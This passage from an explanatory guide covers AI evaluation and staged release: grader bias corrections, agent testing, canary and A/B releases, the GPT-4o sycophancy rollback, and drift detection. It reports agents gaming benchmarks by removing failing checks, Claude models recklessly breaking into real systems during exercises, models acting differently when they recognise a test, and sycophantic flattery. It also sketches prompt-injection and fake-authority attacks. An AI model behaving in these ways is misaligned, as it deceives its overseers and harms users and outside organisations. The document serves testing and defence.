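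Some graders also favour their own output, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found for models that judge images and text. *Judging the Judges* found that this bias varied by model and that graders did not always favour models from their own family. Choosing a grader from another supplier is a sensible precaution, but the retailer should still check it. The retailer can take 50 answers that people have graded, make each one longer or more apologetic without changing its content, and see how many of the grader's verdicts change. If the grader compares pairs of answers, the retailer should show it each pair in both orders.

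### Correcting a model grader

Even a fairly good grader gives a wrong total. Suppose it flags 8% of the assistant's answers as bad. People have checked it on a sample, and it catches 80% of bad answers and passes 96% of good ones. It therefore wrongly flags 4% of good answers, and since nearly all answers are good, these false alarms add up. The true failure rate is

failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of bad answers caught − false-alarm rate)

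or (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04), which is about 5.3%. One can verify this by counting. Of 1,000 answers, 53 are bad and the grader flags 42 of them. It also flags 38 of the 947 good ones, for a total of 80.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted this correction from a 1978 method for medical screening tests and added a confidence interval that also accounts for uncertainty from the human-checked sample, which can be the larger source of error. Suppose the grader scores 5,000 answers and has been checked against human labels on 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. A simplified version of the interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%, which is nearly useless. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because 100 good answers yield only about four false alarms. With 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, the interval narrows to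 3.3% to 7.2%. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many answers of each kind to label next.

Staff must also label a random sample of the answers that the grader passed, as with the insurer's unflagged claims. Otherwise, they will conclude that the grader catches every bad answer.

The correction also depends on the grader's error rates staying the same. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the proportion of bad answers changes, provided that the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good or bad. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when the verdict also depends on something else. For example, a new version of the assistant might have a true failure rate of 4%, but a chattier style that leads the grader to flag 7% of its good answers. The grader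 would then flag 9.9% of the new version's answers overall. Using the old false-alarm rate of 4%, the retailer would calculate a failure rate of 7.8% and reject a version that is better than the old one.

Fiedler found such a reversal with real models answering biology questions. The problem is worse with weaker graders, because the correction divides by the share of bad answers caught minus the false-alarm rate. This difference is 0.76 for the retailer's grader. For one grader in the biology test, it was 0.38 with one model's answers and 0.09 with the other's, which is barely better than guessing. It is safest to have people check a sample from every version the retailer wants to compare. The same applies later, when a grader scores live traffic.

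### Scoring agents

Tests of an agent compare the final state of the system with the intended state rather than relying on the agent's closing message. For example, a retailer restores a copy of its database to the same starting point before each run. A simulated customer then asks for a refund on a broken kettle. Afterwards, a program checks that exactly one refund exists, with the right amount and order number, and that nothing else in the database has changed. The last check matters because an agent can issue the refund and also overwrite the customer's address.

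An agent that sends money before confirming the customer's identity will still pass a check of the final result if the customer is genuine, so a second check examines the trace of the agent's steps. This check should test for rules such as "confirm identity before opening an account" and "never call the payment tool twice for one order" rather than require one fixed sequence of steps, since there are often several good ways to complete a task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that researchers used a language model to check traces this way on a customer-service benchmark. They found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested, which final scores alone would not have revealed.

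Traces also expose cheating. The International Network lists cases where agents searched for benchmark answers online, removed the checks they were failing, or found solution files left in the test environment. It advises reading traces by hand, particularly those from failed or odd runs, and scanning the rest with automated tools that people have checked. Evaluators should also record the exact model version, supplier and settings, because the same model can perform differently when another company hosts it.

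### Repeated runs

If tries are independent, an agent that succeeds on 90% of them has only a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. At 95% per try the chance is 66%, and at 99% it is 92%. To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, the retailer would need an agent that succeeds on almost 98.7% of tries.

Repeated tries at the same task are often not independent. Suppose one agent always completes 90 of 100 tasks and always fails the other ten, while a second agent has a 90% chance on every task. Both average 90%, but the first completes 90 tasks eight times in a row and the second about 43. The first is also easier to fix, because the retailer can send those ten tasks to staff. An evaluator has to run each task several times to tell the two agents apart. NIST found a similar contrast between two sets of benchmark questions on which language models averaged about 83%.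 The models were more consistent across tries at the same question when solving word problems about small tables than when judging whether arguments were valid.

In January 2026 NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a comment on the draft, Princeton researchers objected that it treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and said repeated runs should be a basic requirement. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, running each task five times, and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025 while accuracy rose steadily. They describe these results as preliminary and based on few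 benchmarks.

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November 2026, measured how consistently AI models perform tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times. From those runs they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

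| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five most consistent models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when every answer had to be right. The stricter measure also turned small gaps between models into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every answer had to be right. On average, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail its variants, so a retailer that tests a single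 wording of each request learns little about how the model handles other wordings.

The figures don't give the failure rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong at least once. More than half of the questions included an image, and visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A text-only help desk may therefore do better, while an insurer that wants a model to inspect photographs of damaged cars has more reason to worry.

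### Adversarial tests

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the system fail. One tester tells the retailer's assistant that she is a manager and orders it to waive the returns policy. Another spreads the request over ten innocent-looking messages. A third hides an instruction in the "reason for return" box, hoping the refund agent will follow it. This last attack, known as prompt injection, matters especially for agents because they read text from strangers and can act on it. Testers can attack the insurer's model by changing a fraudulent claim a little at a time until its score falls below the threshold.

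The retailer should count attempts as well as successes. Even an attack that works once in 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if someone repeats it 100 times. The retailer should also test harmless requests that resemble the attacks, because an assistant could resist every attack by refusing all requests, which would make it useless to customers.

The rule that 300 clean trials limit the failure rate to 1% does not apply to deliberate attacks. It holds only if the trials are a random sample of what will happen in use, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed. A clean result shows that the system withstood those particular testers for as long as they tried. Each successful attack should become a permanent test case, so that testers notice if the fault returns in a later version. Testers also need to keep inventing new attacks.

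Systems can also fail without an attacker. The Princeton researchers recommend testing with reworded requests, reordered data fields and simulated failures, such as a payment service that doesn't respond. The agents in their study often coped with technical faults but had trouble with reworded requests.

### Isolating the test environment

An agent may take the actions that a test is designed to detect, so the test must prevent it from affecting anyone outside. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside firm. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

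Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes how the company found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 past runs. That search missed some runs, and the fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic concluded that it and its partner should have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the logs during them. It also thinks the models might never have gone online if their instructions had stated which systems were part of the exercise.

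In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had changed its view, because the models had tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its tests before release had not shown how serious this behavior was. No test had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the setting was simulated or real.

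The retailer's refund agent is far less dangerous, but the same mistake is easy to make with it. If a developer copies the live system's settings into the test environment, including the key to the real payment account, an overnight test can refund real customers. The test environment should have its own empty payment account, invented customers, and a mail server that delivers nothing. Before the first run, someone should try to reach the live database and an outside website from inside the environment and confirm that both attempts fail.

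### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's models treated the real internet as a simulation. Other models correctly suspect that they are being tested, which can distort the results. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect tests, points out that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being assessed, or badly because it infers that its actions have no consequences.

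Researchers still disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour in practice. *SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control simulated robots. When given hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models with downloadable weights also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning mentioned a test. This is only a correlation, since the runs that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. Experiments that directly alter a model's awareness of a test provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments of this kind in which behaviour shifted, but by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting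 Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

Searching the model's written reasoning for words such as "test" or "simulation" is worthwhile, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. The International Network advises reporting any remarks about being tested alongside the results. The retailer can also remove obvious clues, such as a customer called Test User who lives at 1 Example Street and wants to return "Product A". Ordinary spelling mistakes, plausible order histories and past conversations with the names changed make a test harder to tell from real use.

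## Releasing a system in stages

Real customers will do things that no tester thought of, however realistic the test cases are. Organisations therefore often release a system in stages, exposing more people to it as evidence builds up. The system can first run in shadow mode, where users don't see its outputs, then act only after a person has approved each output, and then serve a small share of users as a canary release. A randomised comparison with the old version can follow, and then a full release that can be rolled back, though few systems need every stage.

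### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, which medical researchers call a silent trial, a system processes live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. The insurer can run a new fraud model for a month while its investigators keep working from the old model's flags. Suppose the insurer expected 650 flags based on its tests, but the new model produces 1,400. The live feed must differ from the test file, perhaps because it delivers claims before customers have filled in the date of the loss. The insurer finds this out without delaying any payments, and it also learns whether the model can keep up on busy days.

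Shadow mode can't show how people will respond to the outputs. It also leaves the true outcomes of some claims unknown, because investigators don't look at claims that only the new model flagged unless the insurer sends them a sample.

Shadow mode suits the retailer's customer-service assistant less well. A new version can draft an answer to a customer's first message, but the customer replies to the old version's answer, so the new version's later drafts continue the old version's conversation. The new version's refund tool must also point to a copy of the database, or customers will get their refunds twice. A team can skip shadow mode if the data feeds haven't changed and the main uncertainty is how users will react, as when it rewords a chatbot's instructions.

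### Release with every output reviewed

Next, the system can do real work while an expert approves each output before it takes effect. This protects users and shows how often reviewers disagree with the system, and about what. But it is expensive. At one minute per conversation, approving all 50,000 of the retailer's monthly conversations would take 833 hours, or about five full-time staff, so the retailer might review only refunds above 100 euros. Reviewers also get used to clicking "approve", so the retailer can slip in some outputs it knows are wrong and measure how many they catch. Review makes little sense where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, or where a decision has to come within a fraction of a second.

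Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot in Utah on October 5, 2026 that starts with such a stage. Its app prescribes topical treatments for mild to moderate acne to adults who haven't visited a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system chooses from a list of preapproved treatments. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but its AI policy office can relax such rules for a limited trial, as KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* explains. The office receives monthly reports. Its 12-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the system's outputs cause.

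Physicians review prescriptions less closely as the pilot proceeds. According to the company's plan, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a somewhat different schedule, with one physician per prescription in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly review of a sample in the third.

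To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so review by sample can't begin before December 28, 2026.

The targets are clear, but 100 patients are too few to test them strictly. Suppose each patient gets one prescription. If physicians would agree with the system 92% of the time in the long run, the system has an 18% chance of reaching the target of 95 out of 100. If they would agree 96% of the time, slightly less than the company reports from earlier cases, it has a 21% chance of missing the target. Even if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be 3%. Agreement is also only a proxy for good treatment, because a physician who sees the app's choice first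 may approve something she would not have prescribed herself.

Sampling weakens the check further. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were harmful mistakes, a random 10% sample would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. If the sample missed them all, the pilot would depend on patients reporting side effects, and the weekly check-ins make those reports more likely.

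An earlier Utah pilot shows that the fully reviewed stage can last a long time. The pilot uses a system from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the system's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. The results from the first five months all came from the real-time stage, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

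An agreement rate also gives trivial and dangerous disagreements the same weight, so Doctronic rates each disagreement by medical risk. After about three months, the cases it had reported ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, according to the state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot's suspension. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. As for the later stages, they said that the system must prove safe in each stage before the next begins, and that the state can cancel the pilot. The advocacy group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make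 human review "episodic rather than continuous". The reduction in review is deliberate, since a system saves physicians little time if they must always check everything. The dispute is about how much evidence should come before each reduction, and a few hundred patients provide very little evidence about rare harms.

### Canary releases

A canary release gives a new version to a small, random share of users while everyone else keeps the old one. If the retailer gives a new version of its assistant to 1% of customers, the canary covers 500 conversations a month. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 39% chance (1 − 0.999^500) of occurring at least once in those 500. If staff read only 100 of them, the chance that they see the fault drops to about 10%. For a 95% chance of the fault occurring at least once, the retailer would need about 3,000 conversations, which would take six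 months at 1% of customers or one month at 6%.

A canary is much better at catching common faults. The old version fails in 8% of conversations, so the retailer expects 40 failures in 500, give or take six. If the new version fails in 12%, there will be about 60 failures, which is unlikely to be chance, but if it fails in 9%, there will be about 45, which is within the normal variation. A canary also limits the damage from faults it misses. On full release, the one-in-1,000 fault would affect 50 customers a month, compared with one every two months in the canary.

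The retailer should pick the customers at random and keep each of them on the same version. Testing on employees or volunteers instead could miss problems, because they are more forgiving and few will try to cheat the returns policy. The retailer should also release one change at a time, because complaints about overlapping changes are hard to trace, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Some problems don't appear in a canary, such as a database that slows down only when every customer uses the new version.

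An insurer with 300 claims a month should review every output instead of running a 1% canary, which would cover only three claims. A team should also skip the canary for an urgent security fix, because a canary would leave 99% of users exposed.

### Randomised comparisons and peeking

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one and compares the results. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large enough gap in results must come from the version. Telling a 92% success rate from 90% takes about 3,200 conversations per version, as calculated earlier. With traffic split evenly, the retailer collects these in four days, but it should run the test for at least a full week because weekend customers may differ. If it counts customers who ask again within seven days, it has to wait another week for the outcomes.

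The usual calculation assumes that the retailer looks at the result once, at a sample size fixed in advance, but in practice somebody checks it every morning. Suppose the two versions are equally good, and the retailer tests for a difference at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, stopping as soon as it finds one. Each test has a 5% probability of a false alarm, meaning a "significant" difference produced by chance. If the ten tests were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Because each test includes all the earlier data, the actual figure is about 19%. A retailer that tests 20 updates a year that make no difference will wrongly declare about four of them better or worse this way, instead of one. With unlimited tests, a false alarm is eventually certain. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values and confidence intervals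 "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions while continuously monitoring a test.

The retailer has to check the results during the release, because the reason for releasing in stages is to stop early if something goes wrong. If it can commit to exactly ten evenly spaced checks, it can keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.01 at each. A confidence sequence is more flexible. It is a series of intervals that the retailer can recalculate after every conversation. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at one planned moment, but as *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) explains, a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance that all of its intervals contain the true difference. So if the versions are equally good, the chance that any interval ever excludes zero is at most 5%, however often the retailer checks. The retailer can stop when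 the interval excludes zero, or when it is so narrow around zero that any remaining difference doesn't matter.

For large samples, a common form of the interval's margin is

margin = s × √( 2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²) × ln( √(nρ² + 1) / 0.05 ) )

where n is the number of conversations per version, s is √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)), and ρ is a constant that the retailer chooses before the test to make the interval tightest around a particular sample size. With ρ = 0.05, that size is about 3,200. At 3,200 conversations per version, the margin is then 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary interval. Getting it down to 1.4 points takes about 2.4 times as much data. In return, the retailer can act quickly on a bad version. If the new version succeeds only 80% of the time instead of 92%, the interval will typically exclude zero after about 265 conversations per version, which takes less than a day.

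*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes how Adobe built these confidence sequences into its testing service and tried them on thousands of real experiments.

An A/B test is not worth running when traffic is too low to detect a difference that matters. It is also the wrong tool for a version that might cause serious harm, because it gives that version to half the users. If the test measures the wrong thing, the confidence interval around its result does not correct for that mistake.

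### Full release and the way back

At full release, the retailer should keep the old version ready to run and practise switching back to it. Switching back restores the software, but it doesn't recover refunds already paid or undo the disclosure of an address. Holding each refund for an hour before paying it would give staff time to cancel a faulty batch. If the assistant runs on another company's model, the retailer also needs to know how long the supplier will keep the previous version available. If there is no safe version to return to, the retailer should hand the work to people.

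Before it sees any results, the retailer should write down its criteria for moving between stages. The example criteria below apply to a week of an A/B test. The first row uses the always-valid interval for the difference in failure rates.

| Measure | Go forward | Hold | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed conversations, compared with the old version | Worse by less than 1 point at most | Possibly no worse, possibly worse by 1 point or more | Clearly worse, possibly by 1 point or more |
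| Disclosures of customers' data | None | One suspected case | One confirmed case |
| Forbidden refunds | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more |
| Staff who read conversations | No concerns | Several find something odd | They confirm a harmful pattern |

If the versions are equally good, ruling out a one-point rise takes about 13,600 conversations per version, or 16 days with traffic split evenly. A month of the 1% canary could rule out only a rise of about four points, so the canary needs a looser limit. A hold also needs a deadline, or an unproven version will stay in use because nobody has shown that it is bad. The person on duty must have the authority to roll back at night without calling a meeting.

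### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. It had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had followed most of the steps described above, and its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why those steps failed.

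The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations and a small A/B test, and its own experts spent time talking to the model. The results on the fixed datasets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the new version.

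A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because people often like being flattered and the test compared versions by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The model had also been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, so the test partly measured how well it had learned to get them. But OpenAI already had a written standard to test against, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the spec has an entire section against sycophancy.

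OpenAI watched early usage for two days after the release, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the harm. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

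Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on experts' impressions even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. In August 2025, the company's GPT-5 system card reported that, in preliminary measurements from live use, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

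## Detecting change and lost accuracy in predictive models

After full release, the insurer's fraud model can get worse because customers change, fraudsters change their methods, or a data feed breaks. The insurer could detect this directly by counting the model's mistakes, but investigators may need weeks or months to settle a claim. Until then, the insurer can only monitor the model's input data and scores.

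### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let X stand for the details of a claim that the model uses, such as its amount and region, and Y for the true outcome, fraud or honest. P(X) describes how often each combination of details occurs, P(Y) is the base rate of fraud, and P(Y | X) is the probability of fraud given the details. The fraud model estimates P(Y | X) from past claims.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Suppose the insurer starts advertising to young drivers, and their share of claims rises from 10% to 30%. A claim with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before, but the model was trained on few claims from young drivers and may score them badly.

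In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, so fraudulent claims look as they did before, but their share of all claims changes. If a recession doubles the fraud rate to 4%, the model still catches 80% of frauds and clears 95% of honest claims, and its precision rises from 25% to 40%. But its scores are now too low. The odds of fraud have gone up by a factor of (0.04/0.96) / (0.02/0.98), or about 2, so a claim with a score of 2.5% now has a 5% probability of being fraudulent. Label shift therefore changes P(Y | X) too, but the insurer can correct the scores by multiplying the odds for every claim by this same factor.

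In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes in ways that no such formula corrects. Suppose fraudsters start buying convincing repair invoices. Claims that used to be fraudulent 1% of the time are now fraudulent 5% of the time, but the model still gives them the same low score.

Drift also follows different patterns over time. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. Burst pipes recur every winter, so the insurer should compare January's claims with those of the previous January, not with December's.

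### Data-quality checks

Data faults are common and can look like any of these changes. They were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran. One team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Checks for such faults take little effort and usually reveal the cause, so the insurer should run them before any drift test. Naveed and colleagues list format (the "schema"), completeness, freshness and consistency among the properties to check.

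| Property | Example of a rule | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The region is one of 12 known codes | A partner firm renames its regions |
| Completeness | At most 2% of claims lack a date of loss | The online form no longer requires the date |
| Freshness | Yesterday's policy data arrived by 6 a.m. | An overnight job fails, and the model reads old data |
| Consistency | No loss happened before the policy began | A program matches claims to the wrong customers |

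Some teams apply similar rules to the model's output. One focus group expected about 5% of cases to be positive and said that a jump to 20% would be "a clear signal" of a problem with the population or the model.

The size of a data fault is a poor guide to how much it will harm a model. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out that losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one important feature can degrade it badly.

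The meaning of data can also change while the data remain correct. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and looks up every potential customer, they all gain an enquiry and seem riskier, although nobody's risk has changed. A drift test would detect the shift but could not distinguish it from a real change in the customers.

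### The population stability index

Banks most often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides a feature, or the model's score, into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the insurer chooses four score bands that each held 25% of claims when it built the model. The bands now hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

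| Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |

The products add up to 0.228. None can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another.

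The usual rule is that an index below 0.1 requires no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the model needs rebuilding. The insurer would therefore investigate its index of 0.228. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to an example in a 1994 book on credit scoring, which did not connect them to any particular size of change or account for chance. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) gives 0.2 as the level that typically indicates a significant shift in financial services, a threshold the insurer's index exceeds.

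A fixed cut-off also doesn't adjust for the number of cases. If nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of about (number of bins − 1) / (number of cases). With ten bins, that is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.0009 for 10,000. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of samples of 50 cases in ten equal bins had an index above 0.25 although the population had not changed. When the population had changed enough to give a true index of 0.1, the index exceeded 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 cases and 0.03% of samples of 500.

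Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, used census records to simulate 30 days of monitoring without any drift. With a cut-off of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, on about 12 days when there were 150, and on fewer than one when there were 250.

One solution is to derive the cut-off from the number of cases, so that false alarms have a known probability, but the test can still miss changes when there is little data. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, found that with 200 cases in each sample, such a test detected simulated changes in default risk only 32% of the time. With very large samples, the test detects changes too small to matter. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose that the bank first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points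 in any category, and then test whether the actual shift is larger.

### Three other drift tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible claim amount, it compares the share of old claims at or below that amount with the share of new ones, and the result is the largest gap. If 60% of old claims and 48% of new ones are for $3,000 or less, the gap at that point is 12 percentage points. With n old and m new claims, chance alone produces a gap above

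1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

about 5% of the time. The limit is 27 points with 50 claims in each sample, 6 points with 1,000 and 1.9 points with 10,000.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that the KS test, like most classical two-sample tests, handles only one feature at a time. It can therefore miss a change in how features combine. Suppose large claims used to come from long-standing customers and now come from new ones. If the overall mix of claim amounts and of customers hasn't changed, separate tests on the two features won't detect the shift.

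Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole claims. It uses a function called a kernel, which rates the similarity of two claims from near 0 (very different) to 1 (identical):

MMD² = average similarity among old claims + average similarity among new claims − 2 × average similarity between old and new claims

If the average similarity between pairs of claims is 0.60 within each group and 0.50 between the groups, MMD² is 0.20. If the two groups come from the same population, MMD² is close to zero. To find out how large a value chance could produce, the analyst mixes the claims, splits them at random into two groups, recalculates MMD², and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Two samples of 10,000 claims contain about 200 million pairs. Comparing every pair is slow, so large systems use approximations.

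In the classifier test, the analyst trains a second model to distinguish old claims from new ones, then tests it on claims left out of the training. If nothing has changed, the model will be right about half the time. Getting 540 out of 1,000 right is 2.5 standard deviations above the expected 500, so it is unlikely to be chance. The analyst can also use the second model to list the claims most typical of the new period, which gives investigators somewhere to start.

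The best test has differed between experiments. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered two standard sets of images in many ways, some barely noticeable. With 1,000 new images, the classifier test detected 51% of the changes and MMD on the raw images detected 55%. KS tests on the image-recognition model's output probabilities did best, at 70%. Singh shifted a single feature, age, and found that the KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days, while MMD with default settings detected almost nothing.

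MMD did much better at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. Pullu and colleagues added artificial outcomes to a table of 137.5 million rows and then changed 5–10% of them. A fast version of MMD raised an alarm in 80% of the changed stretches of data and 3% of the unchanged ones. The feature-by-feature KS test raised an alarm in every stretch, changed or not, mainly because of columns that resembled identification numbers. These can differ between old and new rows even when customers behave as before. When the researchers changed less than 0.6% of outcomes, no test was reliable.

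The insurer should therefore try several tests on its own past claims, both as they are and with a change added on purpose. The model's scores are a good place to start, because they combine the features in the way the model uses them.

### False alarms from many tests

False alarms add up across features just as they do across repeated checks of an A/B test. If the insurer tests 100 features every day at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If the features are independent, only 0.6% of days (0.95^100) will pass without a false alarm, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts.

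The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 100 tests, each feature must reach a p-value below 0.0005. This reduces false alarms to at most one day in 20, but it also makes real changes harder to detect. For a typical test, a change that had an 80% chance of being detected without the correction has a 25% chance with it. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that running many single-feature tests with this correction worked about as well as MMD.

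The insurer can also test fewer variables each week, such as the score and the ten most important features, and look at the other 90 features only to explain an alarm. A team in one of Leest and colleagues' focus groups waits until several signals change together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions.

### Drift without lost accuracy, and the reverse

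A drift test may correctly detect a change in the data that has little effect on the model's performance. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived in March 2020. A drift test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave after a delay, but the model's ability to rank patients with a condition above those without it, averaged over 14 conditions, hardly changed.

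That average may have hidden some losses. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, average measures moved by less than 3%, but results for individual conditions varied more.

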